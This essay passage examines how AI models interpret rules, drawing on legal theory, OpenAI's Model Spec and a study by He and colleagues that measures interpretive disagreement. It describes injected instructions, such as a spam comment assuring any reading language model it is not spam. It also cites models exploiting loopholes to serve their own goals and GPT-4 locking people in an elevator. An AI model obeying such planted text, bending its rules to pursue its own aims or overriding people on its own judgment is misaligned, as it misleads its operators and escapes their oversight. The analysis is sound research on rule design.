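Unlike the bystander, who can see a police uniform, a model has to rely on labels to tell who is speaking. The software around it marks each message as coming from OpenAI, the developer, the user or a tool, and the model can't set these labels itself. They play part of the role that Austin gave to accepted procedures. But the pasted article arrives inside a message marked as the user's, so the label doesn't identify its source. OpenAI tells the model to work out where pasted text begins and treat it as if it were in quotation marks. The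 model therefore has to identify the speaker before it can interpret what the speaker meant.

Looking out for imperatives wouldn't be enough. In another example, a developer asks the model whether a blog comment is spam. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and ends by assuring any language model reading it that the comment is "definitely not spam". This is grammatically a statement, but its author is trying to direct the model.

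People can also lend their authority to a text. Suppose a shop's developer gives the model a customer's written preferences and says to follow them for style only. The preferences ask the model to end every response with a thank-you and to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. OpenAI wants the model to say thank you but refuse free shipping, because only the first request is about style and so has become an instruction to the model. Users can lend authority without saying so. Somebody who asks a coding assistant to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the notes that the project's programmers left for this purpose.

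Standing also affects who may argue about a rule. OpenAI tells the model not to let lower-level content influence how it interprets higher-level principles, and generally to refuse to debate how those principles apply to what it is doing. A user mostly can't argue that a root rule doesn't cover their case, the way a defendant's lawyer can argue about a statute before a judge. This makes it harder to talk a model out of its rules, but it would also make it harder for the ambulance driver to have their case considered.

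### How much do models disagree about a rule?

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses a conversation with GPT-4 to show that the words of a rule don't determine how a model will act on it. The model was playing an elevator operator under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. After one passenger said that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, the model locked a later couple inside. When told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them in risked doing more harm than good.

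The main concern here is *constitutional AI*, a training method in which a model judges which of two responses better fits a principle picked at random. Developers then use these judgments to train a model. If "minimise harm" means physical harm in one judgment and hurt feelings in the next, developers will be training the model on inconsistent judgments.

To measure disagreement, He and colleagues gave several interpreters the same rule and the same conversation and asked whether the response complied. They then calculated the *entropy* of the answers:

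D = −Σ P(*y*) log P(*y*)

Here P(*y*) is the share of interpreters who gave the answer *y*. With yes-or-no answers and a base-2 logarithm, D is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. On a panel of five, D is 0.72 with one dissenter and 0.97 with two.

The rules came from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, a list of short principles for choosing between two responses. He and colleagues rewrote 56 of these as requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." The conversations came from WildChat, a large collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. The panel consisted of five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

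For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, about recognising a right to equality and wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85%. These figures overstate how divided the models were, since one dissenter in five is enough to count. But one would also expect interpreters to disagree about rules this vague, since it is hard to say, for example, whether a pancake recipe indicates "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

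He and colleagues then took the five rules that divided the panel most and tested them on 5,000 conversations. They asked the models to judge each response without guidance and again under each of 12 interpretive strategies. The "narrow" strategy corresponds to textualism and the "broad" one to purposivism. The other ten come from *canons*, the rules of thumb that judges use to read statutes. Disagreement was at or near its highest without guidance for all five rules, so giving the models a strategy generally reduced it. Many strategies reduced disagreement over the rule about making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

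The experiment also tested how models read rules when they aren't told which strategy to use. He and colleagues took cases in which the narrow and broad strategies led a model to opposite judgments, and checked which judgment matched its unguided answer. All five models leaned towards the broad reading overall, but most leaned towards the narrow one on some rules, including one against harming or offending non-western cultural traditions. If a company doesn't choose a method, the model will therefore still apply one, and it may change from rule to rule.

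He et al. argue that allowing fewer strategies can't increase disagreement, because there are fewer to choose from, but this isn't true in general. Suppose a response complies under ten of twelve strategies but not under the other two, which gives an entropy of 0.65. If a company keeps those two and only two of the ten, the entropy rises to 1. Choosing a single strategy would avoid this, but only if every model applied it in the same way, and the models in the panel didn't.

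### Rewriting the rule instead

The alternative is to change the wording of the rules without changing the interpreters. He and colleagues tested this by having one model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge each case under all 12 strategies. They selected the five rules that produced the most disagreement and found conversations in which at least a third of the 12 answers fell on each side. A smaller model saw three such conversations and proposed ten new wordings of the rule. The researchers kept the wording with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping once the improvement fell below 0.01. In a second version, they trained the smaller model by rewarding it for reducing disagreement and for changing few characters.

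The table shows the best revisions, with average entropy on 5,000 new conversations.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" them | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and reputation | "respect" them | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
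| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" the right to them | not contain content that violates the right | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" them | "prioritize actions that reduce" risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" them | "prioritize actions that reduce" them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The original disagreements were moderate, and the revisions nearly removed them. The original average of 0.413 is about what would result if one in twelve dissented in every conversation.

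The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition, which probably explains much of their success. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture, so a strict reader could say that a pancake recipe fails to "discourage and oppose" it, while a generous reader would let the recipe pass. Nobody would say that the recipe promotes torture, which is what the new rule prohibits. But the new rule also permits a neutral answer to somebody who is considering cruelty, and the old rule didn't. He and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of this rule changed, although their discussion swaps the old and new versions. They also asked seven people to compare the wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for each revision in the table. The reward for changing few characters is a weak safeguard, because adding the word "not" changes only a few characters and can reverse a rule.

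Low entropy also doesn't show which answer the interpreters agreed on. They might all accept that a pancake recipe complies with the last rule, or all object that it doesn't prioritise reducing risks to humanity. A rule that every response breaks would score a perfect 0. He and colleagues accept that their method improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that the rule does what its authors intended.

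### The case for fixing a method

Courts can tolerate some vagueness because they have ways to limit it. Appeal courts correct judges who read a statute oddly, precedents bind later judges, and courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide anybody. Constitutional AI has nothing comparable, as He and colleagues point out, which makes an ambiguous rule riskier there than in law. A fixed method of reading would at least make two judgments under the same rule more likely to match.

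Fixing one way of reading the rules would also make the company easier to hold to account. OpenAI's March 2026 article argues that a published rule helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and that changes have to be explicit. The same holds for a published method of reading rules. If a company has said that its model reads safety rules by their purpose, a critic can argue that the model got the purpose wrong. But if the model may choose a method each time, the company can defend almost any result by pointing to whichever reading supports it.

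A model with a goal of its own might also choose the reading that serves that goal, as some models did in Choi and colleagues' card game. Discretion over how to read its rules gives such a model more loopholes. A fixed textual method doesn't solve this, because a model can also exploit the exact words, but reviewers would know what to check.

Fallon favored deciding case by case because nobody can foresee everything that would follow from one method. This is less of an obstacle for an AI company than for a court, because a company can test a method before adopting it. He et al. ran their strategies on thousands of conversations, and a company could do the same and look for cases like the ambulance. It would still miss situations unlike any in its tests, but it would know far more about its method than a judge who commits to textualism.

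### Where the rules run out

OpenAI's March article argues that even a very capable model couldn't work everything out from an instruction to be helpful and safe. People disagree about what counts as helpful and safe, and intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value off against another. This is a good argument for having detailed rules, but the same problems limit what a method of reading them can achieve. Textualism doesn't settle whether "harm" includes hurt feelings, since people use the word both ways, and purposivism doesn't settle how broad a rule's purpose is.

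Instructions about how to read must themselves be interpreted. Wittgenstein's point about signposts and tables applies to them, and the results from He and colleagues illustrate it, since their models still disagreed after receiving the same interpretive instructions. More training might bring the models closer together, as it does with travellers and signposts, but they would then agree in practice because of the training rather than because the method was better worded.

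Some vagueness is deliberate. As He and colleagues note, lawmakers may choose a broad standard because they can't predict the future, and reasonable people sometimes value the ambiguity. A company that writes rules for models it hasn't built yet is in the same position. OpenAI compares its Spec to a constitution that needs something like case law for unforeseen situations, and expects that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters.

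OpenAI therefore adds what it calls *interpretive aids*. The Spec's opening statement of goals should help to resolve ambiguities in the rest, though it isn't itself an instruction to the model. The Spec also lists things to consider in difficult trade-offs, such as whether the model can undo an action, and gives short examples of good and bad responses, which OpenAI says usually sit near an important boundary. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the October 2026 version is that many of the new examples aren't near a boundary, because several considerations all point to the same answer. If so, they give a model little help in what Hart calls the penumbra, where it needs examples, because examples from the core teach it only what it could already tell from the rule.

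Judgment has dangers too. GPT-4 used a lot of it in the example of the couple in the elevator, where the doors would have opened under a plainer reading of the law against harming people. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI limits judgment by forbidding the model to pursue goals that its instructions don't state or logically require. For example, a model can advise a user who has fallen out with a colleague, but can't message the colleague on its own initiative. This seems sensible, because a bad interpretation does less damage if the model can only give advice or ask a question.

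A company could fix different methods of interpretation for different kinds of rules. The chain of command already makes a similar distinction about changing rules. It lets hints from context override a guideline, requires explicit words to change a stronger default, and lets nobody change a root rule. For interpretation, the company could apply safety rules whenever either their wording or their purpose covers the case, and read everyday requests by what the person is trying to do. As with Primus's suggestion for constitutional cases, people would know beforehand which method applied.

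### One rule, three readings

A rule in one of OpenAI's 2025 examples can serve as a test case. A developer sets the model up as a maths tutor for a 14- or 15-year-old and writes, "Don't tell the student the answer or full solution", adding that it should give hints instead. The problem is to find the dimensions of a rectangular garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. The answer is 5 metres by 8 metres.

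The table applies three ways of reading to four requests. The purposive column assumes that the rule is there to help the student learn.

| What the student asks for | Fixed textual reading | Fixed purposive reading | Case-by-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| "I got 5 by 8. Is that right?" | Unclear: the student has the answer, but "yes" tells them that it is the answer | Confirm it | Confirm it, unless the student is guessing one number after another |
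| The solution to a problem about a swimming pool with the same measurements | Give it, since this is another problem | Refuse | Refuse |
| The solution, after handing in the homework | Refuse | Explain it | Depends on whether the model believes the student |

OpenAI discusses only the first request, the only one on which all three readings clearly agree. The swimming pool is a loophole that a bright student would find quickly. A textualist like Scalia might close it by pointing out that the two problems have the same answer, but that reader has already started to think about the rule's purpose.

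The last request shows how much a purposive reading depends on getting the purpose right. If the developer also wants to keep solutions from reaching classmates who haven't finished, the tutor should refuse. The developer could settle this by adding a sentence about the rule's aim, which takes almost no effort and would help more than an instruction to "read purposively". Rewriting the rule to apply "until the student hands in the homework" would also work, if the tutor could tell when that happened.

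To compare the methods, the developer could collect several hundred requests like these, including ones that students have really made. Before any model saw them, the developer and some teachers would write down separately what the tutor should do in each case and how bad a mistake would be. Several models would then apply the rule under each method, with the requests phrased in different ways. The results would need four measurements:

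- how often the models agree with one another, which He and colleagues measured;
- how often they do what the developer wanted, counting serious mistakes more heavily;
- how well students and parents who have read the rule and the method can predict what the tutor will do;
- how often a student can talk the tutor into giving the answer.

OpenAI already does something close to the second. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which OpenAI uses partly to check that models interpret it as intended. Comparing methods would mean running such tests on the same rules and changing only the instructions for reading them.

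The textual reading would probably be the easiest to predict, and the purposive reading would probably come closer to what the developer wanted, at least once the developer had stated the purpose. Case-by-case choice would have to come even closer to what the developer wanted to make up for being harder to predict and easier to argue with. If the developer and the teachers disagreed about a request in their own notes, no method could count as right or wrong about it, and the developer would have to decide. The best method for a maths tutor also might not be the best for a rule against helping people to build weapons. A tutor that gives away an answer spoils one exercise, while a single mistake about weapons could do more harm than a great many unnecessary refusals.
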